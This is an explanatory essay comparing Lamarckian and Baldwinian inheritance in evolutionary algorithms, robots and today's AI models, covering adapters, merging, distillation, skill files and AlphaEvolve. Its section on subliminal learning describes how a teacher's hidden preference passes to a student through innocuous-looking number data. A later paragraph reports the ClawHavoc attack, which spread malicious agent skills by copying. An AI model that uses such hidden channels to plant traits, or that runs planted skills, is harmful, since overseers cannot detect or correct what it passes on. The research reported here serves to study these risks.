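On complicated problems, the run with write-back found solutions almost twice as good as those from the run without it. Bodies could improve in both runs, so the difference came from inheritance. Write-back was easy here because gene and body were the same kind of code, and the computer only had to copy the body's code over the gene's. Ackley told Kelly that Lamarckian evolution "very quickly squeezes out the idiots". This is an advantage unless the eliminated individuals would have had useful descendants.

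Whitley, Gordon and Mathias (1994) compared learning with and without write-back, the copying of learned improvements into what offspring inherit. Learning took the form of local search, in which a program makes small changes to a solution and keeps those that help. *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr, 2026) reports that such comparisons showed write-back tends to be faster on easier problems but more often gets stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. Learning without write-back was often slower but found the best solution to hard problems more reliably.

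A string of four bits, scored by a rule that Benito and colleagues use, shows how this happens. The string 1111 scores 4. Any other string scores 3 minus its number of ones, so 0000 scores 3 and is a local optimum. Local search repeatedly flips whichever bit raises the score most. From a string with one or two ones it leads back to 0000, and from a string with three ones it leads to 1111. Suppose a lineage is stuck at 0000:

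- If it is Darwinian, all four bits have to mutate at once.
- If it is Lamarckian, three bits have to mutate at once. When only one or two do, local search restores 0000, and the offspring inherit that.
- If it is Baldwinian, 1000 and 1100 count as equal to 0000, because local search takes all three to the same place. The inherited string can therefore drift from 0000 to 1000 to 1100. One more mutation gives 1110, from which local search reaches 1111.

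Write-back erases the partial changes that lead out of the trap. Benito and colleagues proved that on long strings of such blocks, the Baldwinian method needs far fewer generations than the other two, although repeating the local search in every generation offsets some of this advantage.

They also compared the methods on two standard problems about graphs, which are sets of points with links between some of them. One is to pick as many points as possible without picking any two that are linked. The other, called maximum cut, is to divide the points into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. Each method could evaluate 40,000 candidates per graph. The table gives average scores for three of the twelve combinations of problem and graph type.

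| Problem | Darwinian | Baldwinian | Lamarckian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlinked points, large Erdős–Rényi graphs | 30.7 | 42.1 | 37.8 |
| Unlinked points, large RB graphs | 31.2 | 36.9 | 37.1 |
| Maximum cut, large Erdős–Rényi graphs | 23,549 | 23,857 | 23,862 |

Overall, write-back did somewhat worse than plain learning on the first problem and equally well on the second. On the first, local search could only remove points, which it did until no two were linked. With write-back, the offspring lost those points for good, which probably explains much of the gap. The Lamarckian populations were also less varied than the Baldwinian ones. But variety alone was not enough, since the Darwinian populations were more varied than the Lamarckian ones and still did worst. The comparison is a little unfair to the Darwinian populations, because the budget of 40,000 did not count the steps of the local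 search.

Results for neural networks vary just as much. *Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect in Evolutionary Neural Networks* cites work by Ku and Mak on recurrent networks, which feed their own outputs back in as inputs. In that work, learning improved the search only with write-back. In *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity*, learning performed almost identically with and without write-back. The paper attributes most of the benefit to networks adapting during each test, and a network that can quickly learn all it needs gains little from inheriting what its parent learned.

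### Robots that inherit a learned controller

Hinton and Nowlan expected write-back to run into the translation problem of Planet Lamarck whenever genes affect behaviour in complicated ways. Write-back is also harder in robots whose bodies evolve, because a child may have joints where its parent had none, so the parent's controller may not fit.

Luo, Miras and colleagues (2023) solved this in *Lamarck's Revenge* with a genotype that has room for every joint a robot could have. Their simulated robots consist of a core, bricks and hinges, up to about ten modules in total. Seen from above, any body fits on a grid of 21 by 21 squares with the core in the middle, which leaves 440 squares for joints. The genotype stores 14 numbers for each square: one for the joint's own rhythm, 12 for its connections to joints on nearby squares, and one for its connection to a joint at another height on the same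 square. That makes 6,160 numbers, but each robot uses only a few of them.

A robot's life then goes as follows:

1. The program builds the body from a separate set of genes and looks up the controller numbers for the squares where the body has joints.
2. The newborn robot tries out 280 controllers, starting from the inherited numbers and variations on them.
3. In the Lamarckian version, the program writes the learned numbers back into the same places in the genotype. In the other version it discards them.
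4. A child's body genes come from two parents. Its controller genes come only from the better parent, with random mutations.

A child inherits what its parent learned about using a joint if the child has a joint in the same place. The genotype also keeps the numbers for unused squares, and a descendant with a different body may use them.

The robots had to visit two target points within 40 simulated seconds. Luo and colleagues ran each version 20 times for 30 generations, with a population of 50 robots and 25 new ones per generation. The Lamarckian populations, which used write-back, ended with average fitness about 25% higher and reached the others' final level in about 14 generations. Their newborns also performed better before they had learned anything.

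The variety of bodies fell faster with write-back. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that evolution was finding better bodies sooner, but the best bodies in the two versions looked much alike in the end. Another explanation fits their data at least as well. In both versions, children whose bodies resembled the parent's were fitter, and write-back strengthened this link, presumably because a learned controller works best in the kind of body that learned it. A child with an unusual body then starts at a disadvantage, even if that body would be better in the long run. Thirty generations may be too few to show how much harm this does.

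### Knowledge or just variation?

Write-back changes the genotype, so it gives a population new variation as well as knowledge. Wu, Li and Yu (2026) tried to separate these two effects in *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*. They also mention a recent robot study in which inheritance helped less under pressure for new body shapes.

The simulated creatures live on a 32 by 32 grid, where they rest, harvest or divide. Each inherits a table that rates these actions in 128 situations, and learning adjusts a working copy of it. When a creature divides, its offspring's inherited table moves towards what the parent learned. In the control populations, the inherited table changes by the same amount but at random. Each population could make 512 such changes. The results below show how many of 20 populations filled at least 95% of the grid and kept it filled for a while.

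| Changes that offspring inherit | Populations that filled the grid |
|---|---|
| What the parent learned | 20 |
| Random, but only in situations the parent had learned about | 18 |
| The learned changes, shuffled across the whole table | 2 |
| Random, across the whole table | 0 |

Inherited learning looks indispensable when compared with changes scattered over the whole table, but mainly saves time when compared with random changes in the right situations. With inherited learning, the populations took 2,290 rounds on average instead of 7,160, counting each failure as 20,000 rounds. Much of the benefit therefore came from changing the relevant parts of the table, whatever the direction of the change.

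In another test, Wu and colleagues let populations make their 512 changes, then blanked the preferences of every newborn but left the inherited table intact. Only 6 of 20 populations filled the grid, compared with all 20 when newborns kept their preferences. When the blanked newborns learned with a step size four times as large, all 20 filled the grid. So at least part of the benefit of inheritance is that the young have less to relearn, which agrees with what Luo and colleagues saw in newborn robots.

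Wu and colleagues also reversed the result in one setting, where offspring received a larger share of the parent's energy, by stopping write-back after 1,024 changes. Only 5 of the 20 populations with inherited learning then filled the grid, compared with all 20 with random changes. In a follow-up, the learning populations used up their quota after about 134 rounds and the random ones after 724. The learners reproduced faster, so they probably used their quota to record what beginners knew. With no quota, populations that inherited learned changes were faster in every paired run.

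The outcome also depended on the death rate. Populations filled the grid without any write-back when the death rate was a quarter of the standard rate, and died out even with write-back when it was five times the standard rate.

### When the environment changes

Sasaki and Tokoro (1999) produced the best-known result against write-back. They gave neural networks the task of telling food from poison while the set of materials kept changing, and varied how much of a parent's learning its offspring inherited. According to Thomsen and Rasmussen, populations that inherited none of their parents' learning adapted best to changing environments.

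*Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments* (Luo, Miras and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite result. The robots evolved for 30 generations on ground that started flat or rugged and then stayed the same, changed twice or changed five times. Write-back gave better results in all six settings, with a lead of about 33% in the hardest, which started rugged and changed five times. When the ground turned from flat to rugged, the fitness of the Lamarckian population dropped suddenly but recovered in the next generation. The other population kept declining for another generation or two and had trouble recovering.

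Luo and colleagues also built the best robots and tested them on real ground. The Lamarckian robots lost about 35% of their simulated fitness and the others lost about 47%, but this is weak evidence because there were only two robots of each kind.

The disagreement probably depends on how useful old knowledge remains after the environment changes. Suppose a newborn needs 10 trials to learn a task from scratch, none if it inherits the right knowledge, and 20 if it inherits the wrong knowledge, because it must first unlearn what it inherited. If the environment reverses between one generation and the next with probability c, a newborn with write-back needs 20c trials on average, which is fewer than 10 only if c is below one half. But if outdated knowledge is still partly useful and takes only 5 trials to correct, write-back saves trials however often the environment changes.

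The robots were close to this last case. Most of what a robot learns about moving on flat ground presumably still helps on rugged ground. The ground also stayed the same for at least five generations at a time, and every newborn had 280 trials to adjust. By contrast, a network that has inherited a preference for something that is now poisonous is worse off than one with no preference.

Thomsen and Rasmussen's simulation (2023) shows what happens between these extremes in all three kinds of population. Each agent has a string of 10 bits and collects resources in proportion to how many bits match a string representing the environment. Once it has enough resources, it divides. Darwinian and Baldwinian agents pass on the string they inherited, with an error rate of 1% per bit. Lamarckian agents pass on their current string without errors. To learn, an agent uses a small amount of resources to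 flip a random bit, and flips it back if it then collects fewer resources.

In a constant environment, the Lamarckian population improved fastest under the standard settings. It fell behind when agents rarely tried anything new, or when a single learning attempt used nearly as many resources as reproducing. Thomsen and Rasmussen then scrambled the environment every 100 time steps, giving each bit a 50% chance of flipping. The average share of matching bits was 67% for the Lamarckian population, 60% for the Baldwinian and 52% for the Darwinian. Random strings would match 50%, so the Darwinian population had hardly adapted. An inherited string is no better or worse than a random one right after a scramble, so write-back did no harm at the moment of change and helped until the next one.

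The result was less clear when the three kinds competed for the same space. If they all needed the same amount of resources to divide, the Lamarckian agents dominated in changing environments. Thomsen and Rasmussen then assumed that learning and write-back require extra machinery, which has to be copied too. When Baldwinian agents needed 1.2 times as much as Darwinian ones to divide, and Lamarckian agents needed 1.2 times as much as Baldwinian ones, the Lamarckian agents lost their lead in environments that changed often and drastically but kept it when the changes were small. Which of the other two kinds won depended mostly on how many extra resources learning required.

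Some of the model's assumptions favour write-back. Every correct bit helps on its own, so there are no traps like the one at 0000. Genotype and phenotype are strings of the same kind, so nothing has to be translated back. But the agents learn by blind trial and error, one bit at a time, and a better learning method would probably help the Lamarckian agents most.

How often an agent tries to learn is heritable in this model. In a constant environment, the Lamarckian population ended up with agents that had reached top fitness and no longer learned, because learning used resources and had nothing left to improve. These agents also copied themselves without errors, so learning had been their only source of variation. If the environment had then changed, the population could not have adapted. Hintze's networks that stopped mutating were in much the same position.

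## How AI systems pass on what they have learned

In the robot experiments, a researcher decided whether offspring would inherit what their parents had learned. For the AI systems people use today, inheritance depends on what developers copy. They can copy a model's weights, a small add-on to the weights, text that the model wrote, or a file of instructions, and each passes on something different.

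### Population-based training

One older training method combines selection with write-back. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, developed it at DeepMind to find good hyperparameters. These are settings that ordinary training leaves alone, such as how far the weights move at each step. It works as follows:

1. Many networks train side by side, each with its own weights and settings.
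2. From time to time, the program scores every network on the ability the developer cares about.
3. A network that is doing badly copies the weights and settings of a better one.
4. The program changes the copied settings slightly at random, and training continues from the copied weights.

The settings evolve by random variation and selection. Copies of the better network also inherit its weights, which contain what it has learned so far. Jaderberg and colleagues compare the method with earlier "Lamarckian evolutionary algorithms", in which networks inherited weights while their settings evolved.

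A toy problem from the paper shows why inheriting the weights helps. The score is 1.2 − (a² + b²), so the best possible score is 1.2, and both a and b start at 0.9. Training can reduce only a under one setting and only b under another. A separate training run with either setting ends at a score of about 0.4. A lineage that keeps its reduced a when the setting changes can then reduce b and get close to 1.2. If it restarted with both at 0.9 after each change, it would never get past about 0.4.

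On several video games, population based training learned faster than standard training and reached higher scores. In machine translation, it matched or beat settings that experts had tuned heavily. Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy, meaning it may overwrite a network that starts slowly but would have done well later.

### Fine-tuned copies and adapters

Many developers now do something similar by hand, downloading a model's weights, training them further and publishing the result for others to build on. Gilestro (2026) notes in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, had passed three million models by 2026. Most models on such sites are fine-tuned, distilled or merged versions of a few base models.

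Copying the weights loses nothing, but later training can change or remove what the copy inherited. In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) used Hugging Face's records to track which models were labelled as working with both images and text. Of the models fine-tuned from one with this label, 65.9% had it too, compared with only 0.218% of those fine-tuned from a model labelled for generating text. The labels don't measure ability, and a developer may have changed the label because the new model was meant for another job. But the second figure makes sense, because a text model needs extra components to process images.

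Many AI models descend from a few ancestors. In the recorded cases where developers fine-tuned one image-and-text model into another, donut-base was the parent 28.2% of the time, and the top three parents accounted for almost half. In biology, a founder effect occurs when a few individuals start a population and their traits become common as a result, whether or not those traits are useful.

Developers often train an adapter instead of changing all the weights. The usual kind is called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula

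W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here W₀ is a table of the base model's weights, which stay fixed. B and A are two thin tables of new numbers, and their product BA is the same size as W₀. The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α controls the size of the change. A 4,096 by 4,096 table holds about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-8 adapter for it holds only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

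An adapter contains only what a model has learned since the base model, so it keeps what was learned separate from what was inherited, as the robots' genotypes did. Anyone with the same base can add the adapter and later remove it. The next model inherits everything the last one learned if it starts with both the base and the adapter, but none of it if it starts with the base alone.

Gilestro tested this kind of inheritance over six generations, with three lineages that shared a base model of 1.5 billion weights. In each generation, he trained the parent's adapter on one new skill, such as answering science questions, using 300 examples of that skill and 150 of the skills learned earlier. After six generations, the lineages averaged about 80% across all six skills, as good as a single model trained on all six. Performance on the first skill did not decline. Gilestro notes that a weight file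 makes the inheritance Lamarck proposed "trivial". The old examples probably helped a great deal, but he did not run the experiment without them.

### Family resemblance among two million models

If models descend from one another, relatives should resemble each other. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) checked this for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They compared the models' metadata, not their weights, and treated it as the models' DNA. Each model's metadata is a short record of facts such as its licence, languages and intended task. For each pair of models, they measured how many terms the two records shared, counting rare terms more heavily than common ones. They repeated the analysis with model cards, the longer descriptions that developers write for users.

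Models from the same family were much more alike than models picked at random, but siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent) resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. If a parent's record has 20 entries and three of them change at random in each child, each child differs from the parent in three entries, but two siblings usually differ from each other in five or six. Siblings can be more alike than parent and child only if they tend to change in the same ways.

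Laufer and colleagues found several traits that changed in a consistent direction:

- Licences changed in 15% of cases, mostly from commercial or restrictive ones to more permissive ones or to copyleft, which requires derivatives to stay open. Some of these changes may have broken the terms of the parent's licence.
- Language support narrowed, usually to English alone.
- Model cards shrank to about half the length of the parent's, and about 30% of derived models had text saying that software had generated the card.
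- Tasks changed in 23% of cases, and 95% of these changes fitted a single ordering, which started with basic tasks such as filling in missing words.

Laufer and colleagues attribute these trends to "environmental pressures", a phrase that suggests selection. But the differences they measured between parents and children belong to the transmission term of Price's equation, and the trends could arise even if every model had the same number of children. Selection would require permissively licensed models to leave more descendants than restrictively licensed ones, which comparing parents with children does not test.

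The changes are biased, but not necessarily because of anything a model learned. Developers choose the licence and fill in the record, and software that writes model cards makes sibling models look alike even if their weights have little in common. The study also covers only relationships that developers recorded, and changes to the website affected what they recorded. The study is good evidence of descent with directed change in how people describe and license models. Finding out whether models inherit abilities in the same pattern would require testing the models themselves.

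### Merging several parents

Merging gives a model more than one parent. The simplest method averages the corresponding weights of models fine-tuned from the same base. *Model Merging* (2026) describes this as instant knowledge transfer, which is possible between networks that share a design but not between human brains, which differ in structure.

Averaging the weights of several models dilutes a change that only one of them has learned. With three parents, the merged model gets a third of that change. Fleeming Jenkin raised a similar objection to Darwin's theory in 1867. He argued that if offspring were an average of their parents, a rare useful variant would be halved at every cross and soon be swamped. Genes avoid this because a child inherits a given copy of a gene whole or not at all.

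Gilestro measured the effect of averaging models that each specialised in one kind of puzzle. On hard tasks, a merged model of 7 billion weights scored 41%, no better than the best single specialist. When he kept the specialists separate and sent each question to the right one, the score was 50%. On easier tasks, merging three specialists gave 87%, compared with 81% for the best of the three. Averaging therefore does the most harm when a skill is hard for the base model and only one parent has it.

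Merging can also fail because the parent models have learned to answer the same question differently. Gilestro taught pairs of models opposite conventions, such as sorting lists in ascending or descending order by default. The merged models scored 2% to 16% on the affected questions, compared with 23% to 25% for either parent. Models trained for a long time on unrelated skills merged without this damage. He compares the incompatible pairs to separate species, whose hybrids are often sterile or die.

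In the six-generation experiment, he also made some lineages merge with another lineage in every generation. Their accuracy fell from 65% to 27%. Lineages that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier did much better, at 66%, and those that could decline a harmful merge finished at 79%, about the same as lineages that never merged. Conflicting conventions cannot fully explain the decline, because in one version it started in the fourth generation, before the conflicting skills were introduced. The adapters aged and accumulated skills at the same time, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. Merging gave the lineages an early lead but no lasting advantage.

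### Traits hidden in a teacher's numbers

In distillation, the student gets none of the teacher's weights, and Hintze's experiment showed how much knowledge can be lost that way. Yet a student can also pick up traits that nobody would notice in its training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nief and colleagues, who repeated the experiment, describe the procedure:

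1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. The student trains on the remaining lists, without ever seeing the instruction.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

When asked for its favorite animal, the student model often answers "cat". Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B, a model with downloadable weights.

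Only the student's weights changed, as with the teacher that was told to write short sentences. Anyone who copies the student also copies the preference, so distillation can make a temporary instruction heritable.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect required teacher and student to start from the same base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) explains that the original theory concerns two networks that start from the same weights. Under suitable conditions, training the student on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction that also makes it more like the teacher in other respects. In an unrelated network, there is no particular reason for the weights that affect numbers to affect animals in the same way.

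*Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the finding from preferences to a learned skill. The teacher had trained on counting the letters in words. A student with the same base model became better at counting letters after training on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated requests. A control student, trained on answers from the original model, stayed at 26.6%. A student with a different base model scored about the same as its control, 9.5% compared with 9.3%.

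Tang and colleagues tested the condition more thoroughly with small open models, whose starting weights and training data they could vary separately. They counted a transfer as successful if the student became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student was. The control students had trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| Teacher and student | Successful transfers | Typical rise in probability when successful |
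|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first five rows are for models from the Pythia family, and the last is for transfers between Pythia and another family, OLMo. Every row shows far more successes than chance would produce. Transfer can therefore occur without a shared base, but the effect is then usually small. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models also tended to need long training that damaged the student's command of language. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer through numbers between OLMo and Qwen models.

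Part of the preference shows in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones in which each number appeared as often as in the originals but in no meaningful order. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%. Imitation still passes on only what shows in the outputs, but a preference can show as a slight excess of certain numbers, which a person reading the lists would miss.

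Researchers disagree about how reliable the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile by-product of LoRA, because it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights. It also depended on context. In one test, the student mentioned wolves 50% of the time when the conversation opened with the standard instruction used in training, but only 13% of the time without it, compared with 9% before training.

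In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim about LoRA. They tuned the training step size separately for each kind of student. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest possible adapter named the cat 87% of the time, and a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. With far more lists, full training also passed on the preference. Tang and colleagues also got transfer with full training, so adapters strengthen the effect but do not cause it.

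The objection about context is harder to answer, because a trait that appears only after a particular opening instruction is unlikely to be inherited reliably. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that the student may also acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that studies of teachers that love an animal cannot show whether the student acquires the liking or only the idea of the animal.

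### Learning from published text

Models also learn from text that earlier models wrote and people put online. A new model then inherits from many earlier ones, without anyone having to choose them. Rare knowledge tends to disappear this way, as it does in repeated teaching, unless the training data keeps including new human text.

Gilestro calculated how much fresh text a lineage needs. In his model, knowledge consists of separate items, and each generation learns from n items sampled from its parent and m sampled from real data. He measured diversity as the chance that two items picked at random differ. If m is much smaller than n, diversity settles at a share of about

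2m / (2m + 1)

of the diversity in the real data. One real example per generation preserves two thirds of it, and ten preserve 95%, whether the rest of the training set has two thousand items or two million. The number of real examples matters, and their proportion does not.

Ten real examples per generation are enough to preserve overall variety, but not any particular piece of knowledge. To keep a fact that appears in one real example out of 10,000, a lineage needs at least about 10,000 real examples per generation. Real networks also differ from the model. Gilestro trained a series of image generators on handwritten digits, with each one learning from the output of the one before. Without real data, the 30 kinds of digit shrank to one within 15 generations, while about 10% real data was enough to keep all 30.

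People do not publish everything a model writes, and their choices affect what the next model learns. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves that a model trained to predict the published text learns the pattern that selection has produced, without having to repeat the selection. For example, if programmers publish only the code that works, the next model learns mostly from working code, even if its predecessor wrote a lot of broken code.

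### Is pre-training Lamarckian?

Human text contains a great deal that people learned during their lives. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, therefore calls pre-training on it analogous to Lamarckian inheritance. He argues that frequently used words and word combinations make up more of the training text and so become built into the model. This sounds like Lamarck's law that use strengthens an organ.

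Lamarckian inheritance is a fair analogy for pre-training on human text, because a new model starts with knowledge that others had to acquire. But pre-training fails Hodgson and Knudsen's test for Lamarckian inheritance, because a person who learns to cook and writes a recipe has not changed any instructions that a language model could inherit from them. Pre-training is cultural learning on a very large scale, in which the model learns from the recipe much as Ben learned from watching Anna sort her post.

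The case for treating training text as inherited is a little stronger when the text comes from earlier models. Models add to the whole collection of text and their successors train on it, so one could treat the collection as the inherited material. But competing companies train on much the same text, so it does not give each lineage the distinct traits required for selection between lineages.

Estep adds that pre-training loosely fits the Baldwin effect, because learned information becomes a kind of innate knowledge. This comparison is less convincing, because the Baldwin effect works through selection among genotypes, whereas pre-training puts the learned information into the model directly.

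### Prompts, memories and skill files

An agent can also pass on what it has learned by writing it down, which doesn't change its weights. The text files agents use include prompts with standing instructions and memories with notes from earlier tasks. A newer format is the skill, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025. A skill is a folder with instructions for one type of task and sometimes small programs. The agent sees a short description of each skill and loads the full instructions when a task seems to match.

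Suppose an agent learns by trial and error how to update a company's website and writes the steps into a skill file. Another agent that receives the file can skip the trial and error. If the file counts as part of what agents inherit, this is write-back, because the first agent's experience changed the instructions and the copies contain the change. If a programmer writes the same file from personal knowledge, the change is directed variation.

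Nobody knows how many skills record an agent's experience. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) found explicit signs of AI authorship in 14.4% of public skill files, and the true share of AI-written files is probably higher because many carry no such sign. But AI authorship doesn't show that a skill records experience, because an AI can also write one from knowledge it already had.

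Developers spread skills by copying the folders from one project to another, because skills have no central registry. In July 2026, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026, *GitSkills*) collected 3.8 million skill files from GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They found that 50.5% were exact copies of another file in the collection.

Many other skills are altered copies. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 137,470 skills and found that two thirds had at least one exact or altered copy. In 95% of the matching pairs, the two skills had different authors. Some copies differed by a single line in a file of 17,000 characters. In others, the new author had added a section or moved all the code into separate files.

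Most later changes to skills are deliberate improvements. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied the edit histories of 84,200 skills and found that developers mainly added or refined material and seldom reorganised a skill. Frequent edits were mostly to a small group of complex skills closely tied to particular projects. The study left out skills with three or fewer recorded versions, so skills in general probably change less than those studied.

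An improvement to one copy doesn't reach the others unless someone copies the improved version. In groups of related skills with similar names, Zhu and colleagues found that 67% of the skills had a better version elsewhere, by their measure of quality. Better versions had evidently not yet replaced the worse ones, but the format was still new, and an outdated copy can remain online long after people stop using it.

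Copying spreads harmful skills as easily as useful ones. In January 2026, the ClawHavoc attack put more than 1,200 malicious skills into OpenClaw, an agent platform. Zhu and colleagues started from 938 skills containing code that could be a security risk and found 6,376 related skills, 2,676 of which contained the same kind of code.

A skill file can be copied any number of times without losing a character, but its effect depends on the model that reads it. One model may follow the instructions correctly, while another may misread them or never load the skill. A skill file therefore passes on only part of what determines an agent's behaviour, whereas copying a model's weights also copies the behaviour they produce.

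### Which unit is being copied?

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the things that evolve are whole trained models and their lineages. It proves that they meet the conditions for natural selection if, among other things, models that perform better in use are more likely to be copied or developed further. That assumption is plausible, but only data on which models people copy can confirm it.

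Whole models are also not the only candidates, because people copy smaller units separately and at different rates.

| Unit | How exactly it passes on | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | Exactly, until further training | Software that can run it |
| Adapter | Exactly, until further training or merging | The same base model |
| Dataset written by a model | Exactly as a file, but students learn only part of what its author knew | A model to train, with the same base for most hidden traits |
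| Prompt, memory or skill file | Exactly, until someone edits it | A model that can follow it |

The table does not include merging because merging mixes the weights of several models instead of copying a unit whole. None of the original models can be recovered from the merged model alone.

This is also why merging is a poor match for gene transfer between bacteria, although both combine material from different lineages. Bacteria often exchange plasmids, small rings of DNA that enter a cell intact and leave its other genes unchanged. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares plasmids to the tools an agent loads while running. A tool gives the agent a new ability at once, and removing the tool removes the ability. Adapters and skill files also fit the comparison, since they arrive whole and can be removed. Unlike plasmids, which a bacterium copies when it divides, a tool reaches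 an agent's successors only if someone includes it in their setup. Transferring a tool, like transferring an antibiotic-resistance gene, is not Lamarckian in itself, because the tool already worked before the agent received it.

What gets copied also determines which traits spread together. When developers repeatedly fine-tuned donut-base, any quirk in its weights could spread along with its ability to read images. An adapter becomes useless if people stop running its base model. A skill file depends much less on any one model, so the file and any mistakes in it can outlast the model it was written for.

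## Changes made by design instead of by chance

Developers usually fine-tune a model or edit a skill file to improve it. In organisms, new variants come from mutations, which biologists call random.

### What is random about a mutation

A mutation is random in the sense that its chance of occurring doesn't depend on whether the organism needs it. If a mutation for resistance to an antibiotic occurs once in 100 million cell divisions, it occurs about that often with or without the antibiotic.

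Some mutations are still more likely than others. Swaps between chemically similar letters of DNA are more common than other swaps, some stretches of DNA mutate more than others, and starvation raised the mutation rate in Cairns's bacteria. But these differences don't favour the mutations an organism needs.

Directed variation favours changes that are needed, to some degree. Suppose a program of 1,000 characters has one fault, and each character could change into any of 99 others, giving 99,000 possible single-character changes. If three of these would repair the program, random mutation needs 33,000 attempts on average. A programmer who reads the error message may need two. In general, if a share b of new variants are improvements, finding one takes 1/b tests on average, and knowledge of the problem reduces this number by raising b.

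### Is gradient descent a form of selection?

Most AI training uses gradient descent. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, describes it as a slow adjustment of a network's parameters that reduces its error. For a single weight w and an error E, one step is

w′ = w − η × dE/dw

where dE/dw is the slope of the error and η is the step size. Suppose the error is (w − 3)², so that the best weight is 3. At w = 0 the slope is −6, and a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.6. The error falls from 9 to 5.76, and further steps bring the weight closer to 3. There is only one model throughout, and it has no competitors.

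Selection on the same problem needs a population. If three models with fixed weights of −1, 0 and 1 leave one, two and three exact copies respectively, the average weight rises from 0 to 0.33, although no model has changed. More rounds bring the average closer to 1, but it can never pass 1 without mutation. In Price's equation, all of this change is in the selection term, whereas the change from gradient descent on a single model is all in the transmission term, because a population of one has no differences in fitness.

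So gradient descent is not selection, though the two can have similar effects. If a program makes many slightly different copies of a network and moves the weights towards those of the best-scoring copies, the weights move, on average, in roughly the direction that gradient descent would have moved them. Engineers sometimes train networks this way, but it usually takes far more computation than gradient descent, because one score for a whole network gives little information about any single weight, while gradient descent calculates a separate slope for each.

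Gradient descent also keeps no earlier versions of a network. When a network loses an old task while learning a new one, researchers usually call it "catastrophic forgetting". Erden argues that this name is misleading because training actively overwrites the old knowledge. A population, by contrast, can keep the older variant alongside the new one.

### The giraffe that edits its offspring

Before software could evolve by design, Farmer and Belin (1990) predicted in *Artificial Life* that artificial organisms would probably emerge within 50 to 100 years and then evolve extremely fast. They expected this speed because the organisms would pass on acquired characteristics directly and would innovate by conscious design instead of "random guessing". Human culture already had both advantages, and they thought it had taken only about fifty thousand years to get people to the moon.

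Farmer and Belin called all of this Lamarckian, but their main example is directed variation. In it, a giraffe realises that longer necks would be useful to its offspring and engineers their genes accordingly, rather than passing on a neck that it has stretched. They expected humans to do this editing at first, as engineers change the blueprints of cars, and the artificial organisms to take over as they became more intelligent. That would require programs that can write other programs, which they listed among the unsolved problems.

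### AlphaEvolve

Language models can now write programs, and researchers use them in place of random mutation. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions an early system of this kind, Evolution through Large Models. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

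1. It picks a parent program from a database, along with several others as inspiration.
2. It shows them to a language model together with their scores and asks for an improvement.
3. The language model writes an edit, usually as a passage to find and the text to replace it with.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the new program through tests of increasing difficulty, dropping weak candidates early.
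5. It stores promising programs in the database with their scores.

This is the genetic algorithm used for the Nashville bus timetables, except that a language model makes the changes. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls the model a "mutation operator" with knowledge of the subject.

One task was to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of numbers, called matrices, with as few multiplications as possible. The school method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement of its kind in 56 years. AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that searched for such methods by gradient descent. Fifteen successive edits changed how this program set its starting values, measured its errors and took its steps. Gradient descent adjusted the numbers within each run, and selection acted on the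 programs between runs.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

The language model's knowledge seems to have greatly reduced the number of programs AlphaEvolve had to test. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, needed millions of proposals and did no better with larger language models, while AlphaEvolve needed thousands and improved with better models. But AlphaEvolve also gave its models much more information and could spend hours testing a single program, so better models were not the only reason it needed fewer proposals.

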